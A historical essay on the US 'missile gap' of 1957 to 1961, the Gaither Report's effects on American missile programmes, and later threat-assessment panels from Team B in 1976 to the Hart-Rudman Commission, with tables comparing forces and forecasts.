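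Johnson held a joint hearing of two Senate committees on 29 January to find out "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles told the senators that the new figures reflected additional CIA evidence as well as a new yardstick. He said that the Soviets had made 15 of their 21 successful long-range test flights in 1959.

Dulles was right that the agencies had learned more from testing, but the new figures still depended on guesses about what Soviet leaders wanted and how many factories were at work. The agencies still forecast 140 to 200 Soviet launchers in mid-1961, against American plans for 65 missiles. The low end of that range assumed one factory and the high end two. The official figures supported the critics, although the officials who presented them denied that there was a gap.

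### Looking for launch sites

Angry about the hearing, Dulles ordered a new search of the evidence. Until mid-1959 the CIA section responsible for missile production had fewer than five people working exclusively on where Soviet missiles might be. By April 1960 a task force of about thirty was working on the question.

The Air Force had a long list of suspected Soviet ICBM sites but had not shared its evidence with the interagency missile committee. The committee's chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, had to demand it in writing. In April 1960 a group from the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and NSA reported on about 95 possible sites. It rated one as confirmed, the test range at Tyuratam, none as probable, four as possible, and the rest as undetermined, doubtful or ruled out. Major James Clark of the Army, who led the group, told Dulles that the test range was the only operational site. The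 estimate then in force was that the Soviets would have 35 launchers within three months.

One of the four possible sites was Plesetsk, where the first Soviet ICBMs had entered service in January. The group was therefore wrong that only the test range was operational, but its estimate was far closer to the truth than the official forecast.

Roland Inlow, deputy head of the CIA task force, found a better reason to doubt the forecast. He estimated from American experience that building the sites for 500 missiles on time would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000, and many factories. The U-2 had not photographed most of the Soviet Union, so it could easily have missed a launch site, but a building programme that large should have shown up in many other kinds of evidence.

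Few people outside the task force drew this conclusion. Stoertz wrote that the estimators had decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. This caution was sound when the agencies had seen very little of the country, but it meant the forecast could fall only if somebody proved that the missiles were not there. According to Kaplan, SAC officers went further and claimed in briefings that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, so that a building with no visible missiles could count as evidence of concealment.

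U-2 flights might have settled the question of a missile gap earlier, but Eisenhower stopped them over the Soviet Union for sixteen months during the controversy because the Soviets objected and he hoped for arms control talks. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2, whose targets included suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Flights over the Soviet Union then ended permanently.

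The agencies disagreed so much in the August 1960 estimate that they added 36 dissenting footnotes. The Air Force again gave the highest forecast, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest and most accurate ones.

Senior people dismissed the Army and Navy figures because the two services competed with the Air Force for money. Kaplan adds that Navy intelligence had a reputation for estimating low because its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. But every forecaster had some interest in the answer, so suspicion of self-interest was a poor way to choose between forecasts. Neither side had much evidence, and the Army and Navy may have been right partly by luck.

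British intelligence was more accurate than American intelligence about Soviet ICBMs, though both worked from very similar, if not identical, raw material. British analysts started from different assumptions about what the Soviets were likely to do, so the American forecasts of hundreds of missiles did not follow from the evidence alone. But for most of the period the British did much worse on medium-range and intermediate-range missiles, the kinds that could hit Britain, so their method was not better in general.

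After 1958 the CIA stopped sending national estimates to outside contractors, and RAND's analysts got their figures from the Air Force, or sometimes from SAC. They tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviets had only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought this more than cautious. They did not know that the Army and Navy expected about 50 in mid-1961, or that the true number would be four. In January 1959 Albert Wohlstetter had publicly made RAND's case that SAC was vulnerable to surprise attack, in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. The case did not depend on an exact Soviet total, but the danger was far less urgent if the Soviets had almost no ICBMs.

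### What Kennedy was told

Senator John Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 campaign for president. In October he said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

Day's *Of myths and missiles* uses a letter by Allen Dulles to refute the common story that Kennedy had no better information about the missile gap until he took office. Dulles briefed Kennedy for more than two hours on 23 July 1960 and Johnson, his running mate, five days later, covering Soviet missiles with both. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him to ask the Pentagon.

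Dulles's briefing that July does not show that Kennedy knew the gap was false. The estimate then in force still projected a Soviet lead, and if Dulles briefed from it, he would have confirmed what Kennedy was saying. Day quotes nothing from the letter that shows whether Dulles mentioned the April finding that only the test range was operational. Dulles also did not compare the two sides, because the CIA did not estimate American forces.

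Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers to the lower ones he heard from Eisenhower's officials, and he presented a disputed forecast as a fact. The NSA analyst's view that he had simply repeated the official estimates is therefore too kind. But even an honest briefing in the summer of 1960 would not have shown him that there was no gap.

Eisenhower believed there was no missile gap but could not prove it. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, he called the bomber gap a fiction and said the missile gap showed every sign of being the same. A few weeks later Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters privately that there was no gap. The story leaked, and the White House disowned it.

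McNamara had reached his conclusion before the intelligence agencies did. On 14 February Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the estimates, wrote a note to prepare Dulles for questions from Congress. Kent was confident about how the Soviet missile performed, because the United States could watch the tests. But he did not know how many ICBMs the Soviets had, and he called the evidence on production and deployment so poor that "we would prefer to pass over it completely".

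### Satellites and a spy

Eisenhower approved Corona, the CIA's secret photographic satellite, in February 1958. It failed repeatedly until August 1960, when its fourteenth mission returned a capsule with 20 pounds of exposed film. That flight produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Corona's pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but analysts could now check whole regions for launch sites. In December a second successful mission photographed Plesetsk.

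Analysts also learned that the Soviets were working on a replacement for the R-7. On 24 October 1960 a new missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, and many of the people working on it. Moscow Radio said he had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft had flown to the test range the next day, although no launch followed for three months. They slowly worked out what had happened. New missiles began to fly early in 1961. If the Soviets were waiting for a successor, they had good reason to build few R-7s, which needed enormous launch facilities and used a propellant that could not be stored in the missile for long.

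Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had offered his services to the CIA and the British in August 1960. When they first met him, in April 1961, he told them that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a huge ICBM programme that hardly existed, though the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. He later supplied thousands of pages of secret military documents. The analysts did not rely on his word alone, and in June most agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers, when it had four.

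Satellite photographs taken that summer settled the question. They showed a large complex under construction at Yur'ya, similar complexes at two other sites, and possibly a fourth complex. The launch pads resembled a pair at the test range that analysts thought was built for the new, smaller missile.

At Yur'ya the analysts could see eight launchers at different stages of construction. They judged that work had begun in the autumn of 1959 and would finish in early 1962, so a site took about two years to build. Any launcher that would be ready within a year or so therefore had to be visible already, which let the analysts forecast the number of launchers as well as count them. By September they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many suspected sites had turned out to contain no missiles, though two of the new complexes were in places nobody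 had suspected.

On 21 September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to 10 to 25 and predicted little increase in the coming months. The upper figure allowed for a few sites that satellites might have missed. The agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. They also reported that Soviet factories had been making shorter-range missiles, and that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, most of them aimed at Europe.

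The Air Force's head of intelligence still thought the Soviets had about 50 ICBM launchers. One of his reasons, recorded by the State Department, was that their "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Khrushchev was then threatening the West over Berlin. His threats were a bluff meant to suggest that he had the missiles, and the officer took them as evidence that he did.

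Four days after the estimate, Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had long warned of the gap, summarised its findings in the Washington Post. He wrote that the highest figure for Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to well under 50, too few for a surprise attack. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told a meeting of businessmen that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first.

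In the spring of 1963 Kennedy asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a study of how the mistake had happened. One paper on the subject, "But Where Did the Missile Gap Go?", went to Paul Nitze, who had worked on the Gaither Report and was now at the Pentagon.

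## What the alarm bought and what it cost

The Gaither panel asked for 600 Atlas and Titan missiles by the middle of 1963. At the end of that year the United States had 597 ICBMs, but only 237 were Atlases or Titans. The other 360 were Minutemen, a newer solid-fuelled, silo-based missile that the panel's figure did not include. The year-end launcher counts are from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran.

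| End of year | Atlas and Titan | Minuteman | Polaris | US bombers | Soviet ICBMs | Soviet submarine missiles | Soviet bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 12 | 0 | 32 | 1,515 | 4 | 30 | 104 |
| 1961 | 57 | 0 | 80 | 1,395 | 10 | 57 | 120 |
| 1962 | 183 | 20 | 144 | 1,306 | 30 | 72 | 133 |
| 1963 | 237 | 360 | 160 | 1,055 | 80 | 72 | 150 |
| 1964 | 207 | 700 | 320 | 785 | 180 | 72 | 173 |
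| 1965 | 54 | 800 | 384 | 650 | 225 | 75 | 163 |
| 1966 | 54 | 950 | 560 | 575 | 333 | 78 | 159 |
| 1967 | 54 | 1,000 | 656 | 558 | 701 | 87 | 159 |

The bomber columns are not quite comparable, because the American figures include medium bombers and the Soviet figures leave out about 1,000. The Soviet missile counts are also uncertain. Parkinson and Potter's figures for mid-1962 and mid-1963 are about ten launchers higher than these year-end ones. Neither problem changes the result. At the end of 1963 the United States had seven times as many ICBMs as the Soviets, whereas McElroy had thought a 3-to-1 Soviet lead possible. In 1964 it also passed the roughly 18 Polaris submarines the panel had requested, and by 1967 it had 41.

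Eisenhower had refused to buy hundreds of early missiles partly because he expected to scrap them, and he was right. SAC's last Atlas squadrons became operational in late 1962, and by April 1965 SAC had taken every Atlas and Titan I off alert. If he had bought the 600 missiles the panel recommended, many of them would probably have stayed in service for only two or three years.

### Why McNamara kept building

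Kennedy began changing the missile programme before the intelligence agencies abandoned the idea of a missile gap. In March 1961 he cancelled the last two planned Titan squadrons, postponed a rail-mobile version of Minuteman, and added 150 Minutemen in silos, according to testimony in *Missile Hearings* (1961). On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to at most 25. Two days later, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which still used a figure of 25 to 50, recommended a force of 1,887 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by mid-1967.

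He justified this with a list of targets in the Soviet Union, not with the number of missiles the Soviets had. There were between 1,350 and 2,200 targets by 1967, including cities, bomber bases and missile sites. He assumed that the Soviets had struck first, in a well-planned attack with little warning, and calculated what the surviving American weapons could destroy. He wanted enough to hit the remaining Soviet forces and still hold back a reserve that could destroy the cities.

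McNamara rejected a smaller force that could only destroy cities. He argued that if deterrence failed, the ability to hit Soviet forces would limit the damage to the United States, and that the Soviets might feel freer to attack American allies if the United States could only strike cities. He also rejected a force able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, because it was almost certainly infeasible and would risk provoking an arms race.

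McNamara's goal of being able to destroy Soviet military targets had no obvious stopping point, since every new missile site was another target. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minutemen by 1967, and he proposed 1,000. He said the services' larger forces would cost about $10 billion more over five years and destroy very little extra. This was true of cities, since either force would destroy 79 per cent of urban industrial floor space in his middle case for 1967. But in his worst case, the larger force would destroy 97 per cent of the unprotected Soviet ICBM sites and the smaller one 43 per cent. Although McNamara had used military targets to argue against a small force, his case against a very large one was convincing mainly for cities.

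Uncertainty about Soviet plans was a reason to build some extra missiles, but McNamara had already prepared for it. He expected the Soviets to have 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964 and was confident he would detect a bigger build-up in time to respond. He was also expanding Minuteman production to more than 60 missiles a month, and a new order would take about 26 months to deploy, so he could have ordered fewer and waited. By about 1963 much of the uncertainty had gone, and an estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet force for mid-1964 at 205 to 235 launchers. By then McNamara's goal was 1,200 Minutemen.

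Domestic bargaining probably explains part of the total. In a comment on the programme, apparently from late 1963 and published by the State Department, an official noticed that McNamara's arguments kept changing while his numbers stayed much the same. The official suggested that these might be the lowest numbers McNamara thought the services would accept. Kermit Gordon, the budget director, supplied better evidence in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963). He attached a table that showed what different numbers of Minutemen would add to the rest of the American force in 1969:

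| Minutemen | Soviet deaths, expected case | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 million | 57% |
| 950 | 158 million | 82% |
| 1,200 | 164 million | 89% |
| 1,400 | 165 million | 90% |

Gordon thought the force was nearing a size at which additions would "serve no useful purpose", and that Congress might now accept a slower build-up if the president strongly supported it. He estimated that the other American weapons would kill half the Soviet population without any Minuteman missiles, or 17 per cent in his pessimistic case.

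According to Shapley's *Promise and Power*, a biography of McNamara excerpted on a blog in 2013, McNamara asked Henry Glass of the Pentagon controller's office how many more Polaris submarines to request. Glass told him seven, because that was the number George Mahon of the House Appropriations Committee wanted. This is one man's recollection of a single request, but it fits Gordon's concern with Congress. In *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a draft memorandum of November 1965, McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen, the total he had first proposed in 1961.

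### What the protection was worth

The best case for the panel rests on how the new missiles were protected. McNamara, the secretary of defence, told Kennedy that the United States could have three times as many ICBMs as the Soviets and still be inadequately defended if its missiles were "soft and concentrated". RAND had made this argument about bombers in 1956, the Gaither panel had taken it up, and McNamara was now using it to choose weapons. All the additional forces he proposed were mobile or in protected silos.

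His calculations suggest that this worked and gave RAND an answer to its question, though no one ever tested them. In his worst case for 1965, only 399 of the 3,440 American weapons on alert reach their targets after a Soviet attack, but those still destroy 69 per cent of the industrial floor space in the 170 largest Soviet cities.

Bombers also became harder to catch on the ground. According to a biographical sketch on PaperBackSwap, a book-trading site and a weak source, McNamara raised the share of SAC's bombers on 15-minute alert from 25 to 50 per cent. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* quotes him telling senators that the number of warheads in the alert forces had doubled in 24 months. Polaris submarines stayed safe for longer than anyone could have promised in 1957, and the Joint Committee on Defense Production noted in 1976 that the expected breakthrough in hunting submarines had not come,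 despite billions of dollars of American spending. Even the Arms Control Association, which calls the gap a myth, grants that the panel's findings in one sense led to a "necessary and overdue adjustment".

But most of this protection came too late for the panel's critical period, which was to end by 1962. Only five Polaris submarines were in service at the end of 1961, and the first Minuteman went on alert on 27 October 1962. For most of the critical period the United States relied on alert bombers, a few submarines and the small size of the Soviet force, which had about four ICBMs. The Soviets did not have a force of the size the panel feared, with perhaps three missiles for each SAC base, until about 1964. The panel's advice was sound because Soviet missiles eventually threatened the bases, about five years later than it had expected. A slower programme would also have met that threat,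 but it would have left the United States less protected if the forecasts had been right.

### Cuba

Some historians blame the American build-up for the Soviet decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. They argue that the United States built a large force against an imaginary threat and left the Soviet Union far behind, and that Khrushchev tried to catch up cheaply by moving shorter-range missiles close to the United States.

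The Soviet Union was certainly behind. It had few ICBMs but hundreds of shorter-range missiles, so placing some in Cuba was a quick way to threaten American territory with missiles it already had. *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, a fact sheet based on books by Raymond Garthoff and McNamara, estimates that the Cuban deployment doubled the Soviet missile force. In theory it would have let the Soviets destroy 80 to 85 per cent of American strategic weapons in a first strike, although the rest could still have destroyed the Soviet Union. These numbers make the motive plausible, but they don't show what Khrushchev was thinking. He said he was protecting Cuba from an American invasion, and he may have had both reasons.

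The alarm of 1957 had only a weak connection to Soviet nuclear inferiority during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The first Minuteman went on alert during the crisis, and the extra ones Kennedy had ordered had not arrived. The missiles already in service came from programmes that Eisenhower had started, some of them before Sputnik, and the United States also had about 1,300 bombers. Moscow would have been well behind even if the Gaither panel had never met. Kennedy's plans may still have mattered, because they showed Khrushchev that the American lead was about to grow. Gilpatric's speech in October 1961 may have mattered more. Once the Americans had publicly revealed that they knew how weak the Soviet force was, Khrushchev could no longer rely on boasts and needed missiles that could reach the United States.

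### The Soviet build-up

The Soviet ICBM force grew from 225 missiles at the end of 1965 to 701 two years later, and in 1970 it passed the American total of 1,054. This buildup may have been a reply to Kennedy and McNamara, and Soviet planners did have reason to be afraid. According to *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), the Soviets never kept their bombers on alert, and 142 of the 220 ICBMs they had in 1965 were at unprotected sites. McNamara had designed his force to attack such sites after the United States had already been hit. It would have been much more effective against them in a first strike, though he said he rejected that option. He had himself warned Kennedy that the Soviets would probably find an American first-strike force intolerable.

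The evidence about Soviet motives is thinner. The Soviets had been developing a successor to the R-7 before Kennedy took office, so they were going to deploy more missiles anyway. A wish for equality also does not explain why they kept building after they had caught up, reaching 1,587 ICBMs in 1973. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* describes how analysts struggled for most of the 1960s to find any measure that explained the growth. Many thought Moscow wanted supremacy, but the board responsible for the national estimates doubted that the Soviets could realistically hope for it. The American lead probably affected how fast and how far the Soviets built, but nobody has shown by how much.

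The Joint Committee on Defense Production blamed a "ratchet", in which each side's fear of future inferiority pushed both to build more weapons. It also argued that larger arsenals let planners think about fighting limited nuclear wars, since they could fire some weapons and keep others in reserve. McNamara was already planning for a protected reserve in 1961. The ratchet is a fair description of the pattern, but it does not establish that the Gaither Report started it.

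### Whether there was a deal to be had

A third charge is that the alarm made the United States miss a chance to limit missiles while there were still few of them. The panel itself had urged negotiation, but the Council had not asked any department to study the idea.

The charge that the alarm lost a chance to limit ICBMs is the weakest, because a limit would have required counting them, and inspectors would have exposed Khrushchev's bluff. After satellites had counted his launchers in 1961, a freeze would have held the Soviet Union to about 10 ICBMs against 57 for the United States. The two countries did not agree to limit any strategic weapons until 1972, when the Soviets had about 1,500 ICBMs and the United States 1,054. The Soviets may have been unwilling to sign at any date while they were behind. A ban on missile tests might have been easier to check, since American radars could detect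 the flights, but whether Khrushchev would have accepted one is a guess.

### Did the panel change policy?

Much of the blame and credit above assumes that the report had an effect. Halperin (1961), in *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process*, was sceptical, though he had to rely on newspapers, speeches and testimony because the text was still secret. He pointed out that the Joint Chiefs and the National Security Council had often discussed most of the report's ideas, before and after the panel reported. He called the report's supporters a "pro-spending cluster", though he did not mean that they liked spending for its own sake, and he noted that Sprague was reluctant to endorse any spending programme.

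Halperin compared the report with NSC 68, a 1950 government paper that called for a large military build-up. President Truman received it just before the Korean War and initialled it just after the war began, and it then served to justify spending that the war had made possible. Halperin thought the Gaither Report might have played the same part if Sputnik had led Eisenhower to raise the defence budget substantially. Without the president's support, its backers could do little. Several members campaigned for the programme and considered forming a committee, but they dropped the idea after a leak to the press embarrassed Vice President Nixon. Samuel Lubell's interviews suggest why they needed Eisenhower, since people who talked to him about Sputnik mostly repeated what the president had said.

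Snead (1998), in *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War*, gives the panel more credit, arguing that it provided the government with a blueprint for waging the Cold War and that its advice led to higher defence spending and a larger nuclear arsenal. The Joint Committee on Defense Production saw no immediate effect beyond a slight rise in spending, but noted that Kennedy later got more money for many of the programmes the panel had favoured. A commentator in an online edition of the Committee for Economic Development's 1958 volume writes that connecting the report to the Democrats' military programmes "takes little effort", but their similarity does not show that the report led to the programmes.

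Comparing what Kennedy bought with what he could not get supports Halperin's argument. The panel's two most expensive proposals were missiles and fallout shelters. The Air Force, the Navy and their contractors wanted the missiles, and the United States ended up with more of them than the panel had requested. A small civil defence agency backed the shelters, and Congress refused Kennedy large sums for them. The panel had proposed 600 ICBMs and the United States had 597 in December 1963, but the near match is a coincidence, since McNamara worked from a list of targets and the force was still growing towards 1,054.

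SAC's alert is the best evidence for Snead's argument. The Air Force already knew about the problem from its own exercises and from RAND, but the Pentagon drew up its alert schedule only after the panel had reported to the president. The panel probably brought the change forward by a year or two, which would have been valuable if the Soviet Union had deployed its missiles as early as predicted.

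## Later panels that warned of lost superiority, 1976 to 2001

In April 1976 Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat and vice chairman of the Joint Committee on Defense Production, published the Gaither Report as a warning against new alarms. The government had declassified it three years earlier, but it had not circulated widely. In his covering letter, Proxmire wrote that officials and analysts were again predicting Soviet superiority and calling for better nuclear forces and costly civil defence. In its foreword, the committee complained that Americans had received "annual notice" that the Soviets were overtaking them, and compared the Gaither panel's charts with those the Pentagon was using in 1976.

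Proxmire held a hearing on 28 April, recorded in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976). Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, had reported an "asymmetry" between Soviet and American civil defence, and Proxmire thought the term sounded like a fancy word for "gap". He said that the Gaither Report had "invented the first missile gap".

His first witness was Paul Nitze, who had worked on the report. Nitze corrected the foreword's errors about Soviet ICBMs in 1957 and about arms control, but he treated the forecast less fairly. He said the panel had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1959 and that they had arrived in 1960, which makes the error look like one year. The panel had expected the Soviets to have enough missiles by then to disarm SAC, but they had four launchers.

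### Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who reviewed intelligence work, believed that the National Intelligence Estimates underestimated Soviet strength. Its members included Edward Teller and Edwin Land. In August 1975 the board asked President Ford to let outsiders write a competing analysis, but William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put it off. The board asked again in April 1976, the month Proxmire published the Gaither Report, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed. Two teams of outsiders studied Soviet air defence and missile accuracy. A third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually call Team B.

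The board had reason to complain, because the agencies had overestimated Soviet strength during the missile gap and then begun to underestimate it. In 1964 they saw no reason to believe that the Soviets wanted to match the American ICBM force, but the Soviets passed it in 1970. A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 put it at twice the American estimate.

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the team's members were deliberately chosen from analysts known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. Members of the president's board took an active part in choosing them. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes hoped to recruit Nitze, who joined the team's advisory panel along with Paul Wolfowitz, then an arms control official. The team had twelve weeks to do its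 work.

Team B argued that satellites and listening posts showed what weapons the Soviets had but not what they wanted them for. It said American analysts had filled the gap by assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did, an error it called "mirror-imaging". The team concluded from Soviet doctrine and Russian history that Moscow wanted superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned of a new window of vulnerability, with the danger "cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983".

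Mirror-imaging is a real error, but Team B let its own view of Soviet aims fill gaps in the evidence about weapons. The Soviets had spent heavily on ways of finding American submarines without listening for them, and nobody had seen a working system. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that some systems might already be in service. SAC officers had reasoned in much the same way around 1960 about Soviet missiles that nobody had found. In 1983 the Scowcroft Commission still judged that the open ocean was so hard to search that missile submarines would stay safe for a long time.

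Other forecasts were also too high. Team B expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but later counts found about 235. It saw no sign that the civilian economy would limit Soviet nuclear forces in the foreseeable future, but in 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976. The team also took Soviet civil defence, which it estimated cost about $1 billion a year, as proof that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. The Gaither panel had wanted to spend about five times as much each year on American fallout shelters, even before adjusting for inflation.

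In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered the idea of an outside review legitimate but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. It also faulted the agencies for sending junior specialists to debate famous opponents, and rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". The committee did not judge which side was right about the Soviets. Team B still has defenders, including the National Institute for Public Policy, whose *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of Team B's report and argued that some of the faults it described persist in American intelligence.

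Meanwhile, Nitze took the argument to the public. According to *Team B* on the wiki Powerbase, in November 1976 he helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for higher defence spending and later against SALT II, the 1979 treaty to limit nuclear missiles and bombers. It took its name from a group that had campaigned in 1950 for the build-up proposed in NSC 68, a paper Nitze had largely written.

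Ronald Reagan joined the committee's board in 1979, and several members worked in his administration. The 1975 estimate that Team B attacked had already said that Soviet missiles could pose a major threat to the Minuteman force in the early 1980s. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, on a site hostile to the Team B exercise, quotes a claim that Team B supplied the "intellectual foundation" for the window of vulnerability, which gives Team B too much credit.

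### The Scowcroft Commission closes the window

In 1981 Reagan decided to build the MX, a large new ICBM with ten warheads. Time's *Closing a Window, Slowly* attributes the decision to fear that Soviet missiles were becoming numerous and accurate enough to destroy American ICBMs in their silos. But nobody could find a way to base the MX that was both safe and acceptable to Congress. On 3 January 1983 Reagan set up a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to review the programme (Reagan Library, 1983). Rumsfeld was one of its senior counsellors.

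The Scowcroft Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces* (1983) accepted that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all 1,047 American silos using only some of their ICBMs. The commission then asked how an attack on silos, bombers and submarines together would work.

Soviet ICBMs took longer to arrive than missiles fired from submarines close to the American coast. If the Soviets fired both at once, the submarine missiles would hit the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before the ICBMs reached the silos, and the president would have time to launch the American ICBMs. If they timed both to land together, the United States would detect the ICBM launches and most alert bombers would take off before any warhead arrived. Missile submarines at sea would survive either attack. The commission therefore decided that the near-term vulnerability of the silos was "not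 a sufficiently dominant part" of the problem to justify new silos or missile defences.

The silos were still vulnerable under the commission's reasoning, which relied on warning, on a president willing to act within minutes, and on the Soviets being unsure of both. But the commission considered what would be left of the whole force after an attack, the question RAND had asked in 1956, while people who spoke of a window of vulnerability had usually considered only the ICBMs.

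In 1983 the Scowcroft Commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, designing a small missile with one warhead, and pursuing arms control. It wrote that the small missile did not need a "crash program". The recommended program would cost $19.9 billion over five years, about $3 billion less than the existing plan.

*The New Yorker's* *Notes and Comment* (1983) observed that Reagan had appointed the commission to solve a problem and that the commission "had simply erased it". A critique published by the Belfer Center said that the commission had mainly sought a political compromise on the MX. Both criticisms are persuasive, because putting ten warheads in a vulnerable silo gives an enemy a better reason to strike first, and the commission itself recommended a single-warhead missile for that reason. The commission argued that 100 MXs could not destroy all the Soviet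 ICBMs and so would not threaten stability.

Reagan endorsed the report on 19 April, according to the State Department. Congress later limited the MX force to 50 missiles, and the government cancelled the small missile in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The years Team B had feared passed without a Soviet attack. That outcome fits the commission's judgement but does not prove it, because deterrence may have worked for other reasons.

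### The Rumsfeld Commission and the five-year clock

By the mid-1990s Republicans in Congress thought the intelligence agencies were too relaxed about missiles in hostile smaller states. A panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, reviewed the estimates and left them largely intact. Congress then created a second panel. According to *Rumsfeld Reprise?* (Thielmann, 2003), Rumsfeld chaired it and Republicans chose six of its nine members. Wolfowitz served on it, but so did the physicist Richard Garwin, who had testified alongside Nitze in 1976.

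The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report*, released on 15 July 1998, says that the members had access to data from across the intelligence agencies. They disagreed about how to respond to the missile threat but were unanimous about the threat itself. They concluded that a country with a good missile industry based on the Scud, a short-range Soviet missile, could fly an ICBM within about five years of deciding to, and that the United States might not know of the decision for several of those years. The commission applied this five-year estimate to North Korea and Iran, and thought Iraq would need ten years after international controls ended. Its mandate excluded missile defence, so it recommended only that the government review policies that assumed long warning.

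On 31 August North Korea fired a three-stage rocket. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but its third stage surprised American intelligence. At the Heritage Foundation's event *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat*, the host said this and other tests that year had validated the commission's work. Before the launch, the arms control advocate Spurgeon Keeny had called the commission's warning a new gap (Keeny (1998), in *The New Missile 'Threat' Gap*).

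In 1999 the agencies began to date a new missile threat from the first flight test, rather than from when the missile was ready for military use. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Threat to U.S. ‘Serious,’ Report Warns* reported that the agencies were also, for the first time, presenting what enemies could do over 15 years as well as what they would probably do. This partly reversed the Pentagon's 1960 move from estimating what an enemy could do to estimating what it would do. Thielmann credits the commission and the North Korean launch with creating the political pressure that led the United States to leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal in December 2001.

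Five years after the commission reported, none of the three countries had flown a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017, nineteen years after the report, and Iran had not done so by the end of 2024. The commission's defenders can say that the five years ran from a decision to build an ICBM, which perhaps neither country had made, but the commission had written that both were already pursuing missiles to threaten American territory. As Thielmann argues, it was wrong about their intentions, how fast they could progress, or both. It was right that North Korea would eventually develop an ICBM.

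### The Hart-Rudman Commission

In 1998 William Cohen, the secretary of defence, set up a commission to examine American security over the next 25 years. Two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, chaired it. Its first report, *New World Coming* (1999), predicted that hostile states and terrorists would acquire weapons of mass destruction, that American military superiority would not fully protect the country, and that Americans would probably die on American soil, possibly in large numbers.

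In early 2001 the commission proposed a National Homeland Security Agency that would combine the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the federal emergency agency. It also called for doubling federal research spending by 2010, and ranked neglect of science and education as a danger second only to a weapon of mass destruction exploding in an American city. Newspapers gave the proposals little coverage. A House member introduced a bill for the agency in March, but it did not advance, and in May the new administration ordered its own review.

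On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people. In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which took in all four bodies the commission had wanted to combine. The commission had foreseen where the attack would come and how bad it might be, but not the use of airliners. Its forecast was easier to get right than the others because it covered 25 years and named no attacker.

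### How the judgements compare

| Panel | Forecast | Advice | Government's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B, 1976 | Soviet threat peaking in 1980–83, perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984 | Judge Soviet aims from doctrine and history | Did not reverse its estimate | No Soviet attack, about 235 Backfires in 1984 |
| Scowcroft, 1983 | Silos vulnerable, but the whole force able to deter | 100 MXs, a small missile, arms control | Deployed 50 MXs, cancelled the small missile | No Soviet attack, submarines still safe |
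| Rumsfeld, 1998 | ICBMs within about five years of a decision, little warning | Review policies that assume long warning | Changed its estimates, left the missile defence treaty | First North Korean ICBM test in 2017 |
| Hart-Rudman, 1999–2001 | Mass deaths from an attack on American soil by 2025 | A homeland security agency, more research | Little before September 2001, then a new department | Nearly 3,000 deaths in 2001 |

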